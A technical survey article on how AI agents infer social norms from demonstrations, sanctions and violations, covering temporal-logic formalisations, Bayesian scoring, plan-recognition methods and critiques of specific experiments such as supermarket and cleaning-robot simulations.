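# Inferring norms from demonstrations, sanctions and violations

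## What a norm is in these methods, and what the learner observes

Norm inference is the problem of working out which rules govern a group by watching how its members behave. Researchers in artificial intelligence study it mainly for software agents and robots that join a group without knowing its rules. Multi-agent researchers usually call it norm identification. A norm here is a rule that sorts an agent's behaviour into compliance and violation. An obligation requires something and a prohibition forbids something. A permission is either the absence of a prohibition or an explicit exception to a norm.

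A newcomer to a restaurant watches diners arrive, order, eat, pay, leave some coins on the table and go. Then one diner pays and walks straight to the door, and the waiter shouts at him. The newcomer has seen everything but still doesn't know the rule. The diner may have had to tip or say goodbye, or the waiter may just dislike him. If the waiter shouted because the diner didn't tip, the cause is something that didn't happen, so it doesn't appear in a record of events. A newcomer to a supermarket has a similar problem, even if nobody shouts. Every shopper picks up a basket near the entrance and pays before leaving, but in most shops only paying is a duty.

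### Why agents have to learn norms

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons why writing the rules down for a newcomer fails. Norms are extremely numerous, since communities class almost every behaviour as acceptable or not. They differ from group to group and can shift within a single episode of repeated interaction. People rarely spell them out in full, and many are arbitrary (dress codes, greetings), so a newcomer can't deduce them by considering who might get hurt. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) adds engineering reasons. The newcomer and the existing members may share no vocabulary, bandwidth may be limited, and some agents may be malicious.

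The benchmark *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts a newcomer into small simulated communities, such as a café or a clothing store, each with one hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm. The newcomer has 200 steps to watch and act, and then has to complete new tasks without violating the norm. Claude Opus 5 did best among the models, succeeding in 55.3% of test episodes. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 44.0%, but in 90.7% when the researchers told it the norm, so most of its failures came from not knowing what it was.

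In these communities, a newcomer can still make a forbidden move, so it cannot discover the rule by being blocked, as it would discover a wall.

### States, trajectories and policies

The standard model of what is possible is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) defines an MDP as a finite set of states S, a finite set of actions A, a transition function P(s, a, s′) giving the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, a starting state s₀, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there.

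A trajectory is the recorded path of one agent, called the demonstrator, through states and actions (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁) and so on up to a final state. The demonstrator's policy π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. The learner sees only trajectories, not the policy, so it works from a sample of the demonstrator's behavior.

To connect states with rules, *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) leaves out the reward and labels each state with the simple propositions that are true in it, such as "paid" or "has basket". This is a significant assumption, because the method cannot learn a rule about tipping if nobody thought to label tipping.

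*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) defines a norm as a function that takes an agent's history and returns 0 for compliance or 1 for violation. The function takes a history rather than a single state because a single state may not show whether the agent complied. For example, a shopper standing outside with a bag of apples looks the same whether or not she paid, unless the state records payment.

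### Writing a norm as a formula

Many of these methods write norms in linear temporal logic (LTL), a logic for statements about sequences. It has the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→), plus four operators for time:

- X p: p is true at the next step.
- G p: p is true now and at every later step.
- F p: p is true now or at some later step.
- p U q: q becomes true at some point, and p is true until then.

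A plain obligation to pay is written F paid, and a prohibition on smoking is written G ¬smoking. "Stay inside until you have paid" is ¬left U paid, but this is a poor rule because a visitor who leaves without buying anything violates it. A better rule is G ¬(left ∧ unpaid_goods), which replaces the obligation with a prohibition. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan remark that the distinction between obligations and prohibitions is not fundamental.

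A conditional obligation with a deadline needs a trigger and a time limit. Suppose that a cleaner who finds the river dirty must have cleaned it within three steps:

G (dirty → (X cleaned ∨ X X cleaned ∨ X X X cleaned))

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan use a rule of this kind with a limit of 20 steps, triggered when the river is more than 30% polluted. They store it as a trigger, a goal and a duration, so they don't have to write out twenty alternatives.

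LTL formulas are true or false of infinite sequences, but recordings are finite. No recording can therefore refute F paid, because the shopper might still pay after it ends. Cranefield and colleagues solve this by treating the end of an agent's journey as the deadline. If the agent has not visited a required place by then, they assign the violation to the last step.

### "Will" and "ought"

LTL has no operator for obligation. The formula G ¬smoking ("there is never any smoking") is true both of a town where everybody obeys a smoking ban and of a town without tobacco. The methods add the obligation by treating the formula as something the agent ought to make true and counting any trajectory on which it is false as a violation.

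Researchers have disputed whether this is good enough. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, argued that temporal logic may be unsuitable for real norms. Deontic logic, the logic of duty, has an operator O for "obligatory" and P for "permitted", and O p is equivalent to ¬P ¬p. In LTL, G ("always") and F ("eventually") are related in the same way, since G p is equivalent to ¬F ¬p. This parallel suggests translating O as G and P as F. Governatori tested the translation on an invented privacy act. The act forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but excuses the offence if the collector destroys the data unread. It also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. The translated formulas were true in a case where someone clearly breaks the medical rule.

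Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, replied that the fault lies in the translation, which turned "with a court order, collection is permitted" into "with a court order, collection will eventually happen". They wrote three ordinary LTL formulas that divide all possible histories into fully compliant, compliant after compensation, and violating.

For norm inference the reply seems sufficient, because the learner mostly needs to sort histories. But permission is no longer represented separately. In the formulas of Alechina and colleagues, the court order appears only as a condition inside the prohibition. Explicit operators allow the rule and its exception to be written separately. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, pairs O p with P(¬p | q), meaning that p is obligatory but the agent may omit it in circumstances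 q. One can also write rules about rules ("if A is permitted, so is D") and build deadlines into the operator. *Governing Governance* (2017) describes the notation O(α < ρ < δ), which means that once α holds, the agent must do ρ before δ.

Explicit operators can also distinguish when a duty applies from when the agent must fulfil it. In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little write a supermarket rule as F O has(agent, basket), which means that having a basket will be obligatory at some point. Swapping the operators gives O F has(agent, basket), which means that the agent is already obliged to have a basket at some point.

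### Three kinds of evidence

Demonstrations are trajectories of agents that the learner assumes follow the norms, at least most of the time. Learning from them is safe because the learner violates no norms by watching. But Alcaraz, who reviewed the field, notes that prohibitions are hard to learn from observation alone when everyone complies, because the learner sees no violations. A learner can discover prohibitions by trial and error, but it has to violate them first.

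Sanctions are observable acts of punishment or disapproval directed at another agent, like the waiter's shout. They show that something was wrong, but Wynn and colleagues point out that real sanctions are often silence, avoidance or exclusion, and seldom identify the broken rule.

A labelled violation is behaviour that has been marked as breaking a norm. In Scheutz and Little's supermarket simulator, for example, monitors check for violations before and after each action. The line between labels and sanctions is blurry in experiments. In NormGym, a red cross appears on an agent whenever it violates the norm and never otherwise, so the cross is closer to a label than to a sanction such as a disapproving look. Even so, the language models' beliefs about the norm improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after compliant behaviour.

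### How a learner scores a candidate norm

Most of the methods fix a space of candidate norms, assume a model of how a norm changes behaviour, and score each candidate against the observations. In Cranefield and colleagues' work, agents travel through a graph, and the candidates are all norms of a few simple forms, such as "never visit this node". They assume that an agent first decides whether to comply, then picks a plan at random, from the non-violating plans if it complies and from all plans if it doesn't. Kasenberg and Scheutz search arbitrary LTL formulas and score them by length and by violation cost, roughly the number of time steps one must remove from a trajectory for the rest to satisfy the formula. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021) uses a grammar that can generate infinitely many norms and assigns a probability to each grammar rule, so that needlessly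 long norms start out less probable.

The probabilistic methods rest on Bayes' rule, and its odds form is the easiest to work with. For two hypotheses H₁ and H₂ and data D:

odds(H₁ : H₂ after D) = odds(H₁ : H₂ before D) × p(D | H₁) / p(D | H₂)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the newcomer starts with odds of 1 to 4 that the restaurant has a tipping norm. She assumes that 90% of diners tip if there is a norm and 30% tip if there is none, and that they decide independently. Each tip multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3 = 3, so three tips in a row bring them to 6.75 to 1. A fourth diner then leaves without tipping, which multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.7, or one seventh, and brings them down to roughly even.

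Cranefield and colleagues compute the odds of each candidate norm relative to the hypothesis that there are no norms. They use odds because the ordinary form of Bayes' rule requires a complete list of mutually exclusive hypotheses, and several norms can hold at once, as when a restaurant has both a tipping norm and a smoking ban. They also show that no amount of data can distinguish some norms. If two roads lead from a to d, one through b and one through c, then "after a, don't go to b" and "after a, go to c" have the same effect on travellers heading for d, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 for every journey.

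The 90% and the 30% have to come from somewhere. A common source is the noisily rational demonstrator, an agent that picks better actions more often without always picking the best. Under the Boltzmann choice rule the probability of action a in state s is

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(β Q(s, b))

where Q(s, a) is the value of the action to the agent, the sum runs over all available actions b, and β ≥ 0 sets how reliably the agent picks the better one. At β = 0 it chooses at random.

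Suppose walking out of the shop unpaid is worth 2 to a shopper and queueing to pay is worth 1. With β = 1 and no norm, she pays with probability e¹/(e¹ + e²), or about 0.27. A norm with a violation penalty of 3 lowers the value of walking out to −1 and raises the probability that she pays to 0.88. Observing one payment therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by about 3.3. If β were 5, one payment would multiply those odds by about 149, and one shopper walking out would divide them by nearly 22,000. A learner that overestimates how rational people are can therefore reject a real norm after seeing a single theft. The learner's guesses about the values and the violation penalty matter just as much.

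### Neighbouring problems

Norm inference is most closely related to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Both start from a set of trajectories and an MDP without its reward function. IRL looks for a reward function that would make the observed behaviour close to optimal. This function assigns a number to each state or transition, whereas norm inference returns an explicit statement in some logical language.

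Norm synthesis is a design problem. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* describes it as creating or adapting norms to suppress undesired states, after which a central authority or trusted advisers broadcast the norms to the agents. A synthesised norm is judged by how well it works, whereas an inferred norm is correct only if the group already has it. Authors use these labels loosely. Alcaraz classes as synthesis a result on finding a norm that correctly classifies recorded behaviour, which is much the same task as learning from labelled violations.

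Researchers can also train an agent to behave well without stating a rule. Scheutz and Little object that such an agent cannot cite a norm to justify what it did, and cannot represent a conflict between two norms, only the action it chose. But a learner that states an explicit rule may still have misunderstood the group. Wynn and colleagues tested language models in a community that enforced a single norm, the use of a certain symbol in every message. Its members also had three harmless habits: using another symbol, the word "side" and the made-up word "velmish". One of the rules the models wrote down required all four.

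## Treating what everyone does as required and what no one does as forbidden

The simplest way to infer norms is to assume that the demonstrators comply with them, then treat whatever they always do as required and whatever they never do as forbidden. In Wynn and colleagues' test community, this method would have led to the same mistake the language models made.

If nobody ever violates a norm, then an action that one person took cannot be forbidden, and an action that one person left out cannot be obligatory. It is only a guess that what everyone did is required or that what no one did is forbidden. Something that everyone did may be a duty, but it may also be convenient or the only thing that worked. Observations can therefore only rule out candidate norms, and the learner treats those that remain as the group's norms.

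### Comparing the plan used with the plans available

Most things that nobody does would be useless to anyone. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020, first presented at a workshop in 2013), Oren and Meneguzzi therefore suspect a prohibition only where what the agent avoided would have served its goal.

Their learner and the demonstrators share a plan library, which lists the ways of breaking each task down into subtasks and finally into single actions. For example, one way to travel is to fly, which involves buying a ticket, going to the airport and taking the plane. A plan recogniser uses the library in reverse to infer from the observed actions which task the agent was carrying out, much as a parser recovers the grammar of a sentence from its words. A norm is written O_t z if z (a subtask or a state) must occur in the course of task t, and F_t z if it must not. In one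 of their examples, F_travel(X,Y) at(london) bans passing through London when travelling anywhere.

The learner starts with every possible obligation on its list and no prohibitions. For each recorded run it then takes four steps:

1. It recognises the plan and the goal.
2. It marks everything in the plan as certainly not forbidden, and strikes off any obligation for that task that the plan did not fulfil.
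3. It generates all the other plans that lead from the same starting state to the same goal.
4. It suspects a prohibition on whatever occurs in those plans but not in the one used, unless it has already marked that thing as not forbidden.

Suppose that a traveller can get from Aberdeen to Paris through London, Amsterdam or Dublin, and goes through Amsterdam. The learner now treats Amsterdam as possibly required, and London and Dublin as possibly forbidden. When a second traveller goes through Dublin, the learner rules out a requirement to go through Amsterdam and a ban on Dublin, leaving only a possible ban on London. It never treats Tokyo as possibly forbidden, however consistently travellers avoid it, because the plan library contains no route to Paris through Tokyo.

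In *Norm Recognition in Multi-agents Systems*, a master's thesis that Oren supervised, Lazzarin (2013) tested a version of this method for prohibitions. The map had 16 junctions and 30 permitted one-way roads, and the program added five forbidden roads at random in each of 40 rounds. In each round, three simulated drivers made at least 400 moves in total and never took a forbidden road. An observer who saw every move found nearly all the forbidden roads and wrongly labelled at most two permitted roads as forbidden. The mislabelled roads were almost always the same awkward ones, which no driver had a reason to take.

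### What a single violation does

Suppose a third traveller breaks the ban and changes planes in London. The learner then permanently rules out a ban on London, even if a thousand later travellers avoid it. Likewise, if one traveller skips a required step, the learner permanently rules out that obligation.

A mistake by the observer has the same effect. When Lazzarin let the observer see only every second move, it had to guess the roads in between. A driver seen at junction 9 and then at junction 11 might have gone through 10 or through 13. If the road from 9 to 13 was forbidden and the observer wrongly guessed that the driver had used it, the observer permanently marked it as allowed. On average, the observer correctly identified 3.7 of the five forbidden roads when it saw every second move, and 1.4 when it saw every third.

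Oren and Meneguzzi repair the method by counting. For each possible norm the learner keeps two numbers, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against, and accepts the norm if their ratio exceeds a threshold. If it ends up with both an obligation and a prohibition on the same thing in the same task, it drops both. (In their pseudocode no step ever raises the count against an obligation. This is presumably an oversight, but taken literally it keeps anything that anyone ever did on the list of candidate obligations.)

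This repair scales poorly because there are so many possible norms. A norm can refer to any complete state of the world, and 20 yes-or-no facts make about a million states. With 100 tasks as contexts, the learner would need over 400 million counters. To save memory, it could store only the counters that have changed, but each run changes one for everything in every alternative plan. Cranefield and colleagues, who include both Oren and Meneguzzi, call the repair too memory-intensive for any reasonably sized domain.

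Cranefield and colleagues tested the older method on a random graph of 35 nodes, with demonstrators who violated the norms 1% of the time. By the fifth observation it had inferred about 28 norms, though only seven existed, and it accepted none of the plans that complied. Their Bayesian method, which learns from violations as well as compliance, accepted 86% of the compliant plans by then. The comparison may be a little unfair to the older method, because they set the threshold at 0.5, at which a road that ten drivers used and six avoided can still count as forbidden. They also concede that the test norms were written in their own formal language, which may not match what the older method can detect.

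### Reading duties off single actions

Scheutz and Little do not use the plan library. Their first algorithm handles one state at a time. The first time the learner sees an action in a given state during a task, it records that action as obligatory. If it later sees a different action in that state, it downgrades the first to permitted and records the second as permitted too. It assumes that any action it has not seen is forbidden, unless it has instructions or evidence to the contrary. No later observation can restore a downgraded obligation, so a demonstrator who breaks a norm creates a lasting permission.

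In one of their examples, two shoppers take different routes from the supermarket entrance to the shopping baskets. The learner concludes that both first steps are permitted at the entrance. On every square after that, until the routes meet, it has seen only one action, so it treats that action as obligatory. Taken literally, this means that a shopper who has started down an aisle must not turn back.

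The learner then practises the task. In a state with an obligatory action, it takes that action, and in a state with several permitted actions, it uses reinforcement learning to find the best one. It can become better than any of its demonstrators because it can combine one shopper's good route to the baskets with another's good route to the checkout.

In their experiment, Scheutz and Little used as the demonstrator an agent trained by Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the value of each action in each state by trial and error. The agent received 1,000 points for reaching the baskets, and lost one point for each step and 50 for each norm violation. After 2,500 practice episodes it reached the baskets every time, and it then supplied 1,000 demonstrations. The shop floor has 437 squares, of which 349 remain after excluding the goal and the places an agent cannot enter.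 The algorithm found an obligatory action in 278 of those 349, or 80%.

A learner restricted to the obligatory and permitted actions reached the baskets nearly every time from the start, while an unconstrained Q-learner needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. But the constrained learner began with a thousand successful demonstrations, and on most squares it only had to copy them. The demonstrator had itself needed 2,500 episodes of practice. A comparison with a learner that imitates the demonstrator would be more informative, but Scheutz and Little leave that to future work.

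The algorithm's 278 obligations mostly describe a good route to the baskets and don't look much like the norms of the supermarket. The simulator monitors twelve norms, including bans on shoplifting, walking into shelves and blocking the exit, and none of them specifies which way to walk across an empty floor.

Scheutz and Little also tried maximum entropy IRL on this task. It recovered a reward function similar to the demonstrator's but took about 50 hours, and they conclude that IRL is feasible only for similarly simple tasks. That conclusion goes too far, because IRL has been used on much larger problems. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) introduced the method and applied it to a model of the roads around Pittsburgh with over 300,000 states. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes IRL on a road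 network of 200 million states. Both used shortcuts that suit road networks, but the 50 hours on a 437-square grid was probably due more to the implementation than to the method.

### Obligations from shared states

The second algorithm looks for more general duties by comparing trajectories. It lists, in order, the states that every trajectory passes through, and checks which propositions change between one shared state and the next. If p becomes true, it proposes F O p, meaning that at some point p will be obligatory. If p becomes false, it proposes F O ¬p.

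Scheutz and Little trained a second agent on the whole shopping trip for 75,000 episodes and sampled two of its trips with different shopping lists. They counted a state as shared if both trips crossed the same square, whatever the shopper was carrying. Both shoppers reached one shared square without a basket and left it with one, so the learner proposed an obligation to have a basket. By the next shared square, one basket contained chicken and the other lettuce, so the learner proposed an obligation to have a basket that isn't empty. It later added obligations to have paid and to be at the exit.

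These four are much closer to what people would call norms, but the procedure was almost certain to find them. Scheutz and Little had given the demonstrator a plan with these stages (fetch a basket, collect the items, pay, leave), so any two trips that followed it would share them. Only the obligation to pay corresponds to one of the twelve norms, and the match is imperfect because the simulator only forbids leaving with unpaid food.

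### When the best route looks like the only lawful one

Scheutz and Little call their learner "maximally conservative" and concede that it may mistake the best available action for an obligatory one, and a worse action that nobody chose for a forbidden one.

Suppose that aisle A leads to the baskets in 10 steps and aisle B in 12. One shop has no rule about either aisle, and another reserves B for staff. An agent that loses a point with every step takes A every time in both shops, so the first algorithm infers in both cases that A is obligatory and B forbidden. This is wrong for the first shop. More demonstrations don't help, because the agent would take A with or without a ban on B, so the likelihood ratio is 1 for every trip.

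Uniform behaviour is evidence of a norm only to the extent that people's behaviour would vary without one. If the aisles were instead equally long, and shoppers would choose between them by coin toss if there were no ban, ten independent trips through A would multiply the odds of a ban on B by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

Comparing plans doesn't solve this problem. Aisle B is a real alternative that reaches the same goal, so it may still look forbidden, and Oren and Meneguzzi list unequal costs as a source of false positives. False obligations can arise in the opposite case, when agents have no alternative plan and so all do the same thing.

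Research on robot safety has run into the same difficulty. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, note that methods for learning constraints from an expert often forbid everything the expert did not do, and that such constraints generalise poorly to new tasks. They describe a method by Lindner and colleagues that deliberately treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe and lets the learner only mix the demonstrated trajectories. The learner doesn't need to know what the expert was trying to achieve, but it may do very badly at anything new. Kim and colleagues propose watching experts carry out several tasks in the same environment. A learner that has never seen a shopper walk down aisle B might infer that the aisle is forbidden, but it can drop that constraint once it sees a shopper go there for cheese.

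People sometimes assume that whatever nobody has permitted is forbidden. Stegall, Mikhail and colleagues (2023), in *Underdetermination and Obligation Rules*, call this the residual prohibition principle. They call the opposite assumption, that whatever nobody has forbidden is permitted, the natural liberty principle. They told adults about a farm whose mice have just two rules. Adults who read that mice may visit the red barn and the yellow barn rated a visit to the green barn at 1.93 on a six-point scale of permissibility. Those who read that mice must not visit the red and yellow barns rated it at 5.74.

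Stegall and colleagues explain that the inference in the first result is rational if a teacher who knows the rules has chosen the most informative ones to state. If mice could visit the green barn, such a teacher would have mentioned it. A record of what compliant shoppers do resembles a list of permissions, but the first result doesn't support Scheutz and Little, because a shopper on her way to the baskets isn't choosing her route to teach anyone.

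A better defence of the assumption is that it is cautious. A false prohibition may lead only to a detour, whereas missing a real one leads to a violation. But this justifies the learner's actions, not its statements. Scheutz and Little want an agent that can explain itself by citing norms, and a learner that makes this assumption would cite false ones, such as a duty to turn left at the lettuce.

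Caution also doesn't rule out violations entirely. Scheutz and Little argue that if every action succeeds, the constrained learner cannot violate a norm, because it only repeats actions that compliant agents took in the same state. This holds only if the state records everything the norm depends on. For example, the simulator's exit norm forbids standing too close to the exit for too long. If the state doesn't record how long the learner has been near the exit, and several moves there are permitted, the learner can wander back and forth among them and block the exit, although no demonstrator did.

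### Random outcomes and other layouts

The first algorithm also assumes that every attempted action succeeds. Suppose the floor is slippery, and with each step the learner has a 1% chance of sliding to a square it didn't choose. Over 100 steps, the probability of at least one slide is 63%. If the learner lands on a square that no demonstrator visited, it has no permitted action and no known way back. Scheutz and Little suggest that it could try different actions until it reaches a familiar square, but it might violate a norm on the way. They also suggest that it could fall back on its higher-level obligations or consult a foundation model.

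Behaviour cloning, which trains a learner to copy the demonstrator's actions, has a similar problem. One error takes the learner into unfamiliar states, where it makes more errors. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* notes that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the task's length.

The action-level obligations don't transfer to another supermarket either, because they refer to particular squares. "Go north from this square" may send the shopper into a shelf, which is a violation. "Eventually have paid" would still make sense in the new shop, but the second algorithm finds such obligations by comparing squares that the trajectories share. Trajectories from shops with different layouts may have no squares in common. Scheutz and Little propose that the learner watch shoppers in several environments and form descriptions general enough to cover them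 all.

Oren and Meneguzzi partly avoid this problem by attaching norms to tasks, so that the ban on passing through London applies to a trip between any two cities. But the learner has to know the demonstrators' plan library before it can infer any norms.

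## Finding the temporal-logic formula that best explains behaviour

A learner doesn't need a plan library if it searches the possible rules directly. Kasenberg and Scheutz's 2017 method looks for the LTL formula that best explains a few trajectories. The formula can combine LTL's operators in any way, so the learner can find duties about order and timing as well as simple bans. But the number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their length, and the learner needs a score that picks out the right one.

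### Violation cost

The obvious score is whether the trajectory satisfies the formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz reject it because it treats small and large lapses alike. Someone who smokes once and someone who never stops both make G ¬smoking false. They instead count how many time steps one would have to delete before the rest of the trajectory satisfied the formula φ, and discount later steps:

Viol(τ, φ) = min over N of Σ_{t ∈ N} γᵗ

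Here N is any set of time steps whose removal leaves a trajectory that satisfies φ. With γ = 0.9, someone who smokes at steps 2 and 5 has a violation cost of 0.9² + 0.9⁵, or about 1.4. Someone who smokes at every step has the maximum violation cost, 1/(1 − γ) = 10. Because of the discounting, a single cigarette adds 0.81 to the violation cost at step 2 but only 0.12 at step 20, although the ban is equally strict at both steps.

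The learner also needs the expected violation cost of a policy, and it can't try every set of deletions on every possible trajectory. Kasenberg and Scheutz get around this in five steps:

1. They translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of each state in turn and changes its own state accordingly. For G ¬smoking it needs two states, "kept" and "broken". It starts in "kept", moves to "broken" when it first reads "smoking", and stays there. The automaton accepts a trajectory if it visits certain of its states infinitely often and certain others only finitely often.
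2. They combine the automaton with the MDP. Each state of the combined model is a pair (s, q), where s is the state of the world and q is the state of the automaton, which serves as a memory of the relevant history.
3. They let the agent skip steps at a price. Along with each ordinary action, the agent chooses whether the automaton reads the next state or ignores it. Ignoring it costs 1.
4. They find the pairs from which the automaton can no longer accept, whatever the agent does, and fix the cost of each at 1/(1 − γ). Otherwise the agent would never pay to skip anything, and every formula would have a violation cost of zero.
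5. They compute the cost V of every other pair with a Bellman update, which works out the value of a state from the values of the states that can follow it. They repeat the update until the numbers settle.

The update for a policy π is

V(s, q) ← Σ_a π(a | s, q) Σ_s′ P(s, a, s′) · min{1 + γV(s′, q), γV(s′, q′)}

where q′ is the automaton's state after reading the labels of s′. The first term in the brackets is the cost of skipping the new state, and the second is the cost of letting the automaton read it. A smoker who lights up once can pay 1 and stay in "kept", or pay nothing now and end up in "broken", which costs 0.9 × 10 = 9. So the smoker pays to skip.

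### Why the score subtracts random behaviour

If the learner only minimised violation cost, it would always choose a formula such as G ⊤, which no trajectory violates because ⊤ is true in every state. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore subtract the violation cost of an agent that chooses actions at random from the demonstrator's. The random agent never violates G ⊤ either, so the formula scores zero. The impossible formula G ⊥, where ⊥ is never true, should also score zero, because both agents have to skip every step. Lower scores are better, and a formula scores below zero only if the demonstrator obeys it better than the random agent does.

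Comparing shoppers with a random agent also filters out rules that nobody could break. Shoppers never walk through walls, but neither does a random agent, so "never walk through a wall" gets no credit. The comparison helps less with rules that nobody wants to break, because a random agent lacks the shopper's goals as well as the norms. A shopper who goes straight to the baskets differs from a random agent in almost every respect, and the learner can attribute the difference to a norm when it is only due to the shopper's goal.

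The second objective is the length of the formula, counted in symbols. Without it, the learner could keep adding clauses that describe the recordings more and more exactly. Kasenberg and Scheutz treat the two objectives separately and keep every formula that is Pareto efficient, which means no other candidate is at least as good on both objectives and better on one. The designer then has to choose between a short formula and one that explains more.

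The search uses genetic programming and considers only formulas that begin with G. It evolves a population of 100 formulas over 50 generations, swapping parts between formulas and changing symbols at random. Each experiment runs the search 20 times for each score.

### What happened and what the agent was trying to do

Kasenberg and Scheutz define two versions of the score. The state-based version uses only the states the demonstrator passed through. It finds the lowest-penalty set of steps to skip and assumes that the demonstrator acts at random after the recording ends, so that unobserved compliance does not improve the formula's score.

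The action-based version builds a policy from the demonstrator's choices. In states where the demonstrator acted, the policy picks at random among the actions the demonstrator took there, and in all other states it picks at random among all actions. The learner then computes the violation cost of this policy. Scheutz and Little's first algorithm also uses the actions taken in each state, but it forbids all other actions there.

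The two versions give different results when the demonstrator is unlucky. An experiment called SlimChance has two states, good and bad, and two actions, trying and not trying. Trying leads to the good state 1% of the time, and not trying always leads to the bad state. The demonstrator's rule was G good, so it tried at every step. In three recordings of ten steps each, it reached the good state once.

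The true formula was Pareto efficient in all 20 runs with the action-based score, but in only two with the state-based score. With the state-based score, the impossible formula G ⊥ was Pareto efficient in 18 runs. Kasenberg and Scheutz conclude that a learner that ignores actions misses what the demonstrator was trying to achieve.

The conclusion is right, but the 18 runs are strange evidence for it. Both formulas have a reported state-based score of −0.314. By the definition, G ⊥ should score 0 and G good about −0.85 (with γ = 0.99), because the one success saves the demonstrator a skip. G good, the true formula, should have won, so the tie looks like a fault in the program. The state-based score does fail when the agent never succeeds, which has a 74% chance of happening in 30 tries. G good would then score about +0.14, which is worse than G ⊥.

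The action-based score doesn't depend on this luck. Always trying makes 1% of steps good and acting randomly makes 0.5% good, and the learner can calculate both figures from the MDP. The learner found the true formula 20 times out of 20, but this is less impressive given how few formulas of that length there were. With one proposition, the only two-symbol formulas that begin with G are G good, G ⊤ and G ⊥. Some longer formulas explained the behaviour better than the true rule, so a designer who cared mainly about explanatory power would have chosen the wrong formula. For example, G (good ∨ X good), which forbids two bad steps in a row, scored −0.94 against −0.46 for the true rule, where lower is better.

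### When a simpler rule beats the true one

The second experiment, CleaningWorld, has 77 states and five actions. A robot with a small battery has to vacuum a dirty room, and its rule is G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), or "keep vacuuming until the room is clean". The world is deterministic, so the three recordings were identical. The robot vacuumed twice, recharged, vacuumed twice more and recharged again, leaving one unit of dirt.

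| Formula | Symbols | State-based score | Action-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| G roomClean | 2 | −208.70 | −72.74 |
| G F roomClean | 3 | −216.91 | −75.16 |
| G ((X vacuum) U roomClean), the true rule | 5 | −215.79 | −75.11 |
| G ((X roomClean) ∨ vacuum) | 5 | −217.41 | −75.65 |

No run returned the true rule, although the search generated it. G F roomClean is shorter and scores better on both versions, so the true rule could not be Pareto efficient, even with a faster computer or a better search.

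Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest that the simpler formulas, especially G roomClean, arguably describe the behaviour better because they are shorter and produce the same trajectories. This is a fair defence if the aim is to imitate the robot in this room. But G F roomClean describes a goal, while the true rule prescribes a means, so a robot that swept the floor with a broom would satisfy the formula and violate the rule. If vacuuming is the only way to clean the room, no recording can distinguish the formula from the rule.

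The scores also depend heavily on what the learner assumes happens after the recording. The room was never clean during the recording, so the state-based score for G roomClean comes entirely from the assumed future. An agent with a charged battery and one unit of dirt left will probably finish cleaning even if it acts at random, but one that starts with five units probably won't.

A run on CleaningWorld took over five hours with the state-based score and about nine hours with the action-based one. With 100 formulas in each of 50 generations, the action-based run took about 6.6 seconds per formula. The runs are slow mostly because the learner has to rerun the Bellman update for every candidate formula, and the time for one round of updates grows with the square of the number of states. Kasenberg and Scheutz call the method "certainly intractable" for much larger problems. They also assume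 that the learner knows every transition probability and that there are no other agents, which is awkward for a method meant to learn the norms of a group.

### Filling in a template

Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, use neither an automaton nor an MDP. They restrict the search to formulas that join together three kinds of clause:

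- G τ: a condition τ always holds, for example that the demonstrator's wrist stays away from the centrepiece of a dinner table.
- π → F ω: if the situation calls for a subtask (π), the demonstrator eventually completes it (ω).
- π₁ → (¬ω₂ U ω₁): if the situation calls for the first subtask, the demonstrator doesn't complete the second before it.

The user supplies the propositions and the list of possible subtasks, and the learner only selects which clauses to include. In one test, a simulated agent visited four places in a fixed order and avoided five threats. Restricting the order to a single chain leaves 2⁵ × 2⁴ × 4! = 12,288 possible formulas. The learner samples them using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk that spends more time on more probable formulas.

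Without an MDP, the learner can't calculate how probable a trajectory is under each rule, so Shah and colleagues instead assume that a demonstration has an even chance of satisfying each clause by accident. A formula with n clauses then gets a likelihood proportional to 2ⁿ for each demonstration that satisfies it. If a ten-clause formula and a six-clause formula both fit, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the longer one by 2⁴ = 16, and five demonstrations multiply them by about a million. To allow for mistakes, they set the penalty for breaking a formula so that one violating demonstration cancels out four satisfying ones.

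When the likelihood omitted this bonus and depended only on whether the demonstrations satisfied the formula, the learner tended to return simple, uninformative formulas, for the same reason that minimising violation cost alone selects G ⊤.

This substitute takes much less computation than a Bellman update, but it doesn't account for what is possible. "Never put your hand through the table" gets the same bonus as "never touch the centrepiece", unless the user leaves the first formula off the list. Kasenberg and Scheutz's comparison with random behaviour would have given that formula no bonus.

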